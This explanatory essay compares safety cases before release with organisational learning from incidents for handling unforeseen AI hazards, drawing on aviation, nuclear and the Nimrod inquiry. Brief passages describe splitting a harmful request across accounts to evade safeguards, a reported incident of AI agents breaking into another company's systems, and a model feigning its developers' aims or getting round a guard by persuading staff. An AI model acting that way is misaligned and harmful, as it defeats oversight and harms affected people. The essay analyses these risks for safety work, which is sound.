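# Learning from incidents or demonstrating safety before release: two ways to handle unforeseen AI hazards

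## What are the two approaches, and what do they disagree about?

An AI system has an unforeseen hazard if it can cause harm in a way that nobody identified before people began using it. Developers test systems before release, but they can only write tests for failures that somebody has imagined, and some failures appear only in use. People who work on AI safety have proposed two ways to deal with this. The first relies on organisations to notice failures quickly, report them honestly, work out the causes and change what they do. The second requires developers to show before release that a system is safe enough, and to hold it back if they cannot.

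Both ideas are older than modern AI. Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents, and nuclear power for demonstrating safety in advance.

### Safety cases

The standard tool for demonstrating safety is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Most AI researchers take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the wording of the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case must explain why the results justify the conclusion, so good test results or a checklist of best practice do not qualify on their own.

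*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through one risk, that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, and divides the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot turn someone without technical expertise into a competent attacker of, say, a water company. Nobody can check that directly, so the developer argues from something that can be checked. It splits the attack into two steps, finding a weakness in the software and exploiting it. For the first step, it replaces the claim that the model is bad at finding weaknesses with the claim that the model does badly on a particular set of test problems about finding them. The evidence is the model's score, which should be no higher than that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

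Each of those steps depends on an assumption. The split must leave out nothing important, and the test problems must resemble real work. Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a step, and they want developers to include defeaters in the case.

This kind of argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous ability. For a model that has it, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases the case for safety on safeguards. In the paper's example, the developer pays a red team to extract harmful answers from an AI assistant and records how long each success takes. A quantitative model converts those times into an estimate of how much extra harm novices would cause with the assistant's help.

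*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the general proposal to use safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It describes a process in which the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. In the paper's illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

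The sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, and for some further training. Once those improvements exceed the margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish, which are company-wide policies. They concede that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for much more dangerous models, and that critics accuse safety cases of creating false confidence.

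### Organisational learning

Organisational learning is the process by which an organisation detects failures, finds their causes, changes its practice and keeps the change. If a team fixes a fault but the knowledge leaves with its engineers, the organisation has not learned in this sense. Collecting reports is not enough either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the bodies gathering AI incident reports define and classify incidents so differently that analysts struggle to compare them.

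Much of the material for learning comes from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If two airliners pass too close but land safely, investigators can study nearly everything they would have studied after a collision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that this practice should be brought to AI because waiting for severe failures before changing the controls is inefficient as well as unsafe. There is no agreement yet on whether a near miss is an "incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harms, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, limits its definition to harm that has happened.

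Whether anyone reports a near miss depends on safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report problems and act on them. One common habit is to investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating such a culture as a component that a company can install. Culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to take them. For example, a company can introduce a reporting form without making employees willing to use it.

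Adaptive management is a more deliberate version of the learning approach, with roots in fisheries and forestry. Managers treat a decision as an experiment, monitor the results and revise the decision on a planned schedule. An AI company working this way might decide what it will measure and when it will widen or withdraw access, then release a model to a few thousand users.

### What makes a hazard novel

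A novel hazard is a source of harm that nobody had identified when the system was assessed. People use "unforeseen" more loosely, which causes trouble because the word covers three situations that call for different responses.

The assessors listed the hazard that the model might help someone attack a water company. An example of an unlisted hazard is that thousands of businesses might run their accounts through the same model, and it might make the same error in all of them on the same morning.

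Now suppose somebody does attack the water company with the model's help. The assessors had listed this hazard but hadn't considered what caused it here. They had tested what happens when a user asks for the attack in one conversation, but the attacker split the request across a dozen accounts so that each piece looked harmless.

Suppose instead that the assessors considered split requests but judged that very few people would take the trouble. Then someone publishes a free program that splits requests automatically, and thousands of people try it. The assessors knew the hazard and its cause but underestimated the likelihood.

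These errors affect different parts of a safety case. The outline by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that the assistant can cause a given class of harm only by helping novices along one named pathway. An unlisted hazard either makes that claim false or falls outside the class, in which case the argument can be sound without covering the hazard. An unlisted cause undermines a lower-level claim, that the red team's test requests represent what users will ask for. A misjudged likelihood undermines the claim that the quantitative model errs on the side of caution, since one of the model's inputs is an estimate of how much time a novice would be willing to spend.

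The three kinds of surprise also make different demands on a learning organisation. It can correct a bad estimate by counting events, and it can find an unlisted cause by investigating events in a category it already watches. Finding an unlisted hazard is much harder, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong when no category exists for it. People who say that no safety argument can anticipate everything usually have unlisted hazards in mind, though many real surprises are probably of the other two kinds.

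### The two positions

The case for learning from incidents starts from the fact that new hazards keep appearing after any list of them is written. Sidhu and colleagues name unexpected behaviour, deliberate attacks and unplanned uses as sources of failures that assessments before release cannot anticipate. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, and recommend a system for reporting adverse events.

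On this view, a developer that puts all its effort into the argument before release will be well prepared for the hazards on its list but unprepared for the rest. Good monitoring and honest reporting help with both kinds of hazard. They also carry over to the next model, whereas an argument about one model goes out of date when that model does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were incidents in commercial services, not catastrophes, but they suggest that automated monitors miss many problems that only attentive people catch. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error on broader grounds long before this debate.

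The case for demonstrating safety before release starts from the fact that learning from incidents requires a failure and people able to use the lesson afterwards. Later correction cannot undo irreversible harm, but irreversibility alone does not settle the matter. Every death is irreversible, and aviation has still learned a great deal from fatal crashes, because the industry and nearly all of its passengers survived each one. The argument is strong where the first failure could be so large that preventing a second would be little comfort.

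The argument for demonstrating safety before release also applies when the developer cannot undo the release. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a model that anyone may download, which the developer cannot withdraw when a problem appears because other people have copied and redistributed it. They conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight than one for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. An organisation that relies on learning from incidents might understand the failure perfectly but be unable to act on that knowledge.

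Another question is who should carry the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers tend to know more about their systems than regulators do, so it is efficient to ask developers for the explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster. Whether people can misuse a system depends on which safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. If the risk depends on these choices, it is reasonable to ask developers to show them before release.

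By the end of 2026, calls to demonstrate safety in advance covered training and internal use as well as release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's proposals include a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models judged unsafe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) may continue. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

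Advocates of each approach accept more of the other side's premises than they sometimes admit. The California report, for example, says that no policy will prevent every harm, but also warns that some harms from powerful AI may be irreversible.

### Why general-purpose models sharpen the dispute

A nuclear reactor does one job in one place, and the engineer who writes its safety case knows what that job is and who will operate the reactor. Buhl and colleagues expect that a general-purpose model, by contrast, will usually be released widely to many users who do open-ended things with it. The "stated use" in the definition of a safety case then becomes close to "whatever people think of", and the list of hazards has to grow to cover it.

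A model's abilities are also uncertain on the day of release, because users find new ways to prompt it and other companies connect it to tools its developer never tested. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a margin for later improvement in their sketch, but that margin is a forecast and can be wrong.

AI systems also change quickly. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, during a public debate about slowing down. A single model can also keep changing after release. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered tricks for getting round the safeguards, so within days the system in use differs slightly from the one the red team tested.

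People who favour learning from incidents take the rapid replacement of models as proof that safety arguments about one model become outdated too quickly to be of much use. Rapid replacement also makes learning harder, because a three-month investigation may finish after most users have moved to a new model that fails in a different way.

### Where the approaches overlap

The two approaches are not strict opposites. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case, as engineers in other industries understand it, runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service, and that its authors keep revising it. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because the test planes did not crash.

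Some of the AI work already includes learning. In their template, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors for cyberattacks unlike any known one, has a procedure for revising the safety case when one appears, and can respond effectively. They do not try to list every new form of attack. Clymer and colleagues also put a time limit on the response. Suppose a developer needs a month to correct a problem. It must estimate an upper bound on the risk one month ahead, allowing for the possibility that the safeguards suddenly stop working, and keep that bound below the highest risk it will accept. If the bound is right, a correction that starts today will be finished before the risk exceeds that level. They say the one-month figure is arbitrary, but their condition shows that a safety argument can rely on learning only when the developer can correct problems faster than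 the danger grows.

Organisations that learn from incidents also test before release, and what they learn can lead them to demand more proof of safety. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

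The two approaches still disagree about what must be in place before anyone uses a model. Imagine a developer that has tested for every hazard on its list, monitors every conversation and could withdraw the model within a day, but has no argument about how much damage an unlisted failure could do during that day. Someone who favors learning from incidents would release the model, perhaps to a small group at first, because use is the only way to discover hazards missing from the list. Someone who wants safety demonstrated first would wait because the developer lacks that argument.

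## Can a safety argument cover a hazard nobody has listed?

To account for unlisted failures before release, a developer has to cover them in its safety argument. Whether it can do so depends on how a safety case gets from a list of hazards to the conclusion that a system is safe.

### From a list of hazards to a conclusion

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers handle hazards in a system such as an autopilot. The engineers write down what the autopilot has to do and what it will interact with, including the weather, the sensors and the pilots. Then they do a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which these could combine to cause harm, such as the aircraft pitching down without a command. For each hazard, they write requirements meant to remove or reduce it, and check that the requirements would work. Remedies can bring hazards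 of their own (a fire suppression system can fail), so the engineers repeat the process until the list of hazards stops changing. Then they show that the finished autopilot meets the requirements.

Some risk usually remains. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, as Feakins and colleagues explain. The British test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

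Suppose forty hospitals want an AI agent to order their medicines. Each hospital runs its own copy, which reads email, checks stock, places orders and pays suppliers. The developer's assessors find four hazards and write a safety argument for each.

| Hazard | Why the risk is acceptable | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudster | It can pay only accounts on an approved list, which it cannot edit | Testers sent 500 fake invoices and the agent paid none | A fraudster might take over an approved supplier's account |
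| It orders the wrong drug | A pharmacist checks every order | In a trial, pharmacists caught all 30 errors that testers had planted | Pharmacists may check less carefully after a year |
| It reveals patients' data | It has no access to patient records | An audit of its permissions | Staff may put a patient's details in an email |
| It lets a vital drug run out | A separate alarm sounds when one week's supply is left | Tests of the alarm | The stock count may be wrong |

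One morning a news report warns of a shortage of an antibiotic. All forty copies read it and order three months' supply. The pharmacists approve the orders because each is for the right drug at the right strength from an approved supplier. Hospitals that do not use the agent can no longer buy the antibiotic, and their patients go without. Everything in the table is still true. The harm came from forty sensible orders arriving at once, and the assessors had examined one hospital at a time.

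The four arguments show that every hazard listed in the table is under control. The conclusion that the agent is acceptably safe concerns every hazard that exists, so it also requires the premise that the table omits no serious hazard.

Assessors can only indirectly support the premise that they have listed every serious hazard. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, ask for a separate argument about how the assessors generated, reviewed and updated their hazardous scenarios. A careful search by people who know the work makes a serious omission less likely. But a search that missed a hazard can look just like a complete one, so evidence about the search doesn't show that the list is complete.

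Experience in aviation suggests that the remaining safety problems lie in deciding what to guard against. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the safety requirements specified. They trace all the failures involved to the requirements themselves or to the work that produced them, including the hazard analysis. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not account for a false reading from a single sensor. The hazards of general-purpose AI models are even harder to list than those of aircraft because the models' uses are so open-ended.

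### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the problem starts with the task of writing a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to produce such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they started with. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems she identifies.

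The bias probably harms the search for hazards more than the arguments about listed ones. If the hospital assessors overrate their fake-invoice test, a sceptical reviewer can still read about the test and ask how good the fakes were. But if the assessors never looked for a hazard, the reviewer has no claims about it to question.

Reviewers may be biased too. In a 2014 thread titled *NYTimes* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases draw regulators into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". The question is fair, because anyone who checks another person's work, in any form, can be too easily satisfied. Still, Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*,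 reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

A *NYTimes* contributor who had written a paper against safety-case regulation in the United States preferred prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. Such rules leave less room for wishful argument, but they are a poor substitute for safety cases when hazards are novel, because rules derived from past accidents cover only what has already gone wrong.

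### Nimrod XV230

The best-known failure of a safety case involves Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to Risktec's summary of his findings, *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the most likely cause was that fuel overflowed from a tank during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed.

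The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, worked on a safety case for the aircraft from April 2001 to March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the finished work left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

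Haddon-Cave (2017) gives further details in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The crews and engineers who operated the Nimrods did not help write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The compartment where the fire started had no system for putting out fires, although it held fuel pipes close to pipes at 400 degrees, and the safety case did not address this.

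Nimrod is better evidence for Leveson's point about bias than for any claim about novel hazards, although critics often use it to show that safety cases miss hazards. Haddon-Cave counts the fatal risk among the 40% that nobody had properly closed off or mitigated. Somebody had therefore listed it, but the people who accepted the safety case did not insist that it be dealt with.

The air force also failed to learn from its own incidents. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, which the review said should have been a "wake up call". *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, criticises managers for not monitoring trends in the leaks or analysing earlier duct failures. The air force had both a safety case and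 years of warnings, but it handled both poorly, and neither made up for the failure of the other.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would aim to manage risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

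He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments, that the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" can hide how rough the mitigation is. The word "identified" causes a further problem, because the claim can be true even if very few hazards have been identified.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

One reply to Leveson is to make authors attack their own safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, who regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in this kind of work, require this in their method, Assurance 2.0. Anyone may attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, and the authors must either refute it or record it as an accepted risk. The authors can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute that. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers can see which doubts were considered.

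The method also sets a standard for evidence. Instead of asking whether a test result fits the claim, the authors ask how much better it fits the claim than its opposite. One of the measures they recommend is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. Take the claim that the hospital agent will not pay fraudsters, and suppose for simplicity that a sound agent would certainly reject all 500 fake invoices. If the fakes were crude, a gullible agent might also have had an 80% chance of rejecting them all. With logarithms to base ten the result then scores about 0.1, which is very little support. If the fakes were so good that a gullible agent had only a 1% chance of rejecting them all, the same result scores 2.

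This guards against an author who selects favourable evidence. A reviewer using it on the Nimrod safety case would have had to refute or accept each open hazard by name. The benefit is less certain for unlisted hazards. Under Assurance 2.0, arguments should be "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. That standard depends on what the assessors can think of. A reviewer looking for ways that forty well-behaved agents could cause harm might think of the antibiotic, particularly if she had once worked in drug purchasing, but another might not.

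Someone can attach the general defeater "this list is incomplete" to a safety argument. No evidence will fully refute it, so the argument's authors have to record it as a risk they accept. This is more honest than leaving unstated the premise that the list is complete, but the risk owner still doesn't know how large the risk is.

### Looking at the whole system

Another reply is that assessors miss hazards because the scope of their assessment is too narrow. Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, connect arguments at several levels. An argument about the AI model supports an argument about the larger system that contains it, which in turn supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The second argument has to show that the larger system stays safe outside its intended operating conditions as well as within them.

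Their example of a satellite that detects wildfires shows what the wider view adds. By considering the fire service rather than only the accuracy of the image classifier, the assessors identify two hazards: crews may not hear of a real fire, or they may be away at a false one when a real fire starts. The service must therefore identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in its area, report a fire within three hours of its start, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

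Engineers can do a lot about a hazard once somebody has identified it. The York group describes an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm the patient. The system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while doctors had made them in 3% of the same cases. Retraining the system with a penalty for large changes and information about the relative change in dose reduced its figure to 8%. But the penalty applied only to the one dangerous behaviour the researchers had identified, and there was no reason to expect it to prevent others.

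The wider view could quite possibly have saved the antibiotic. Assessors who drew the boundary around the national drug supply instead of one hospital would have had a reason to ask what forty copies might do together. Bloomfield and Rushby give similar advice, warning that minor risks can become intolerable when an AI system repeats them on a vast scale. But assessors still have to draw the boundary somewhere and list the hazards inside it. The whole-system approach improves that list, but the safety argument still needs the premise that the list is complete.

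### Putting a limit on the harm

Some safety arguments do not need a complete list of causes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer could argue that the core holds plenty of fissile material but that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring it into a dangerous arrangement. A much stronger argument is that the core, by design, does not hold enough for a nuclear explosion. That argument holds whether an operator's mistake, an earthquake or a cause nobody has imagined starts the meltdown.

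If every way of causing a certain harm requires at least a certain amount of something, and the system can never supply that amount, then the system cannot cause that harm. This argument covers unlisted causes as long as both premises hold, but it applies only to that harm. The argument about fissile material, for instance, does not rule out a release of radiation.

The hospital agent shows why it matters what a developer limits. A daily spending cap of £20,000 would limit the loss from any kind of fraud, including kinds the assessors had never heard of. It would not prevent the shortage if three months of the antibiotic cost £3,000. If the developer had limited each order to two weeks' supply to reduce waste, forty hospitals could have taken at most 80 hospital-weeks of the drug in one morning, instead of about 520. That limit would have reduced a harm nobody had foreseen, because the harm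 happened to depend on the quantity the developer had limited. But the limit applies separately to each copy of the agent, so with 4,000 hospitals the total would rise to 8,000 hospital-weeks.

What enforces the limit also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby favour "guards", simple and well-tested components outside the AI system that check its behaviour while it runs. They compare the usual practice of adjusting the AI model itself to letting the fox guard the henhouse. For the hospital agent, a few lines of ordinary software could reject any order above two weeks' supply. That works unless the agent can change the software or get round it, perhaps by persuading staff to phone the supplier.

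The argument by Goemans and colleagues that a model is not capable enough to help with a cyberattack is of the same kind. If the model lacks the skill, it does not matter which attack somebody tries. But physicists know the reactor's limit holds because they understand why too little fissile material cannot explode, while developers infer what a model cannot do from tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think that red-teaming and similar tests give very low confidence when nobody understands how the system works. So the same reasoning applies to AI, but it is unclear whether developers can establish its premises today.

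Engineers also assume limits on what the outside world will do to a system. The designers of a nuclear plant choose the worst events it must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and these stand in for many smaller ones. The judgement of what is credible can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery from events beyond the design, which include known dangers that people dismissed as well as unknown ones. They want developers to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed it, and whether recovery would then be possible.

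### How AI researchers have built safety cases

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers had borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They objected to the focus on release and made several criticisms of how researchers choose and handle hazards.

Feakins and colleagues find no consistent rule for what counts as a hazard. An influential proposal from 2024 covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under this proposal, a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal is a hazard from the beginning or only once somebody can foresee enough deaths. This matters for novel hazards because a new kind of failure may first appear in a minor form, which assessors looking only for catastrophes have a reason to ignore.

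They also object that the template by Goemans and colleagues goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. The objection is about notation, but the claim that lacks an argument is the one about attacks nobody has seen before.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, whose main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The claim rests on controlling two dangers: the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each, they want evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. They say that these are two of many possible dangers and that the example is an illustration. Even so, it has the same gap as the hospital table. Their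 proposals would make the treatment of listed hazards much more thorough, and earlier work on hazards during development might well lengthen the list, but they do not show how to argue about hazards that remain unlisted.

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this comparison no longer supports AI safety cases if they leave out the methods those industries rely on. The comparison also depends on safety cases having worked in those industries.

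### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has good evidence either way. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reports a large amount of research on how to structure and review safety cases but very little on whether they improve safety. Habli and Hawkins also wrote the BIG argument, so they are not hostile critics. That later paper, written with colleagues, concedes that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful.

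Leveson goes further, claiming that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil and gas, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that this bold statement drew particular attention to her paper during the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A higher rate does not show that safety cases cause accidents, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules.

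Comparing an industry with its own past is not much better. Britain brought in safety cases for nuclear power after the Windscale fire of 1957, for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Disasters on that scale are rare, so the years that follow one will usually look safer whatever the regulator does. Regulators and frightened companies also tend to change several things at once.

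The evidence that safety cases can go wrong is more concrete, though it comes from individual inquiries. Some of what Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case had already come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001. A railway inspector told that inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Investigators find such faults because an accident gives them a reason to look, and there is no public inquiry when a safety case works, for example by leading an engineer to move a fuel pipe.

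## How do organisations learn from failures they did not foresee?

The Royal Air Force had years of warnings that its Nimrods leaked fuel, so incidents alone are not enough for an organisation to learn. Someone has to notice that something has gone wrong and report it to people who can act. Those people then have to find the cause, correct it, check that the correction works and warn others who face the same danger. These steps make up the learning loop, and an organisation can fail at any of them.

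### Where the learning loop breaks

The purchasing agents show how a failure can go undetected. Each of the forty hospitals saw only that its antibiotic had arrived. Other hospitals ran out, but shortages are common, so nobody would know that the agents had caused this one unless somebody compared orders across hospitals.

Organisations also overlook events that they can see. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether American airlines could keep improving safety once accidents had become rare. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the airlines changed their procedures after accidents, including those at other airlines, but did so after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk.

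People who notice a problem may keep quiet for fear of blame. Amy Edmondson, who studies management, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes her conclusion that many failures go unreported as a result. These figures are guesses, but executives have little reason to exaggerate how unfairly their own organisations treat people.

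Investigators often stop at the person closest to the accident. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, in which investigators attributed 96% in large part to the flight crew. An airline that accepts such an explanation may replace the pilot and assume the problem is gone.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes an airline that had two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, the pilot had decided to take off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline looked beyond these errors and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had put both the pilot and the mechanics in a hurry.

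When a failure is rare, it is difficult to check whether a correction works. Suppose a failure happens at random, about once every five years. Even if the correction does nothing, there is an 82% chance that the next year will pass without a recurrence. Managers could easily take that quiet year as proof that they had solved the problem.

Other organisations may not hear of the lesson, or may not act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan give the example of the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators found that Air France had not made changes to the water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995. Ross (2017) complains in *Challenges in sustaining rail safety* that even within one organisation, knowledge is often lost when key people retire or change jobs. He also describes a fatal railway accident in New South Wales in 2009, and expected that the investigation report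 would probably never become public.

### Correcting an error or revising an assumption

Argyris and Schön (1978) distinguished two kinds of learning in *Organizational Learning*. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the goals and assumptions behind their actions. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and assumptions. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* uses the usual analogy of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching on the heating when the room gets colder than that is single-loop learning, while asking whether 68 degrees is the right temperature is double-loop learning.

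The airline with two accidents could have told pilots to de-ice and given mechanics a checklist for engine covers. Both would have been sensible single-loop corrections, but neither would have reduced the pressure to leave on time. In the hospital example, the developer could limit orders of the antibiotic, but the agents might then cause a shortage of a different drug the following month. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop assuming that it can judge the agent's safety one hospital at a time.

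Unlisted hazards usually call for double-loop learning, because the assumptions behind the list often kept those hazards off it. Argyris and Schön thought the main obstacle was defensive routines, the habits people in an organisation use to protect themselves from embarrassment or threat. For example, an executive who has built a career on punctual flights will not want to hear that punctuality caused two accidents. An annotated summary of Argyris's *Double loop learning in organizations* (1977) adds that the difficulty is greater in older and more successful organisations, which suppressed their deepest disagreements long ago.

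Most incidents do not justify reopening an organisation's basic assumptions, and an organisation that did so every time would get little done. People can use Argyris and Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning to see what kind of change they are making, but not to decide which kind a particular incident needs.

### James Reason's safety culture

The psychologist James Reason (1997) tried to describe an organisation in which the learning loop would work. He treats safety culture as a set of interacting parts that people acquire by learning together. His aim is an informed culture, in which the people who run and operate a system know what currently threatens its safety. That requires a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses, and a learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and makes large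 changes when necessary. He also wants a flexible culture, in which authority passes in an emergency to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.

Reporting depends on a just culture, which Reason (2000), in *Human error*, defines as a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. A just culture still punishes recklessness, but Reason says that aviation organisations that had begun to draw this line judged that only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events were culpable. In principle, people could report the other 90% without fear of punishment. Edmondson's executives, by contrast, said that their organisations treated most failures as somebody's fault.

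A bad culture can also make safeguards that look independent fail together. Dangerous industries use several layers of defence, so an accident happens only if all of them fail. If three layers each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three will fail together one time in a million. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argues that culture is pervasive enough to open gaps in every layer at once. For example, pressure to save money may leave an alarm broken, an inspection undone and a crew badly trained, which makes the chance of all three layers failing together much higher than one in a million.

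### High reliability and normal accidents

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers. With the psychologist Karl Weick, they developed what became known as high reliability theory. They found that these organisations trained people intensively, had backup for important tasks, and were ready to let junior people stop an operation. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. His commanders diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

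Weick argued that these organisations cannot rely on ordinary trial and error, because an error could be disastrous, so they learn from simulations and stories about close calls instead. Airlines do the same, but, as Haunschild and Sullivan note, there are too many possible combinations of events to simulate them all.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some systems, such as nuclear power stations, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident, however careful the staff are. These systems have both interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can follow at the time, and tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the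 system, not because they are common.

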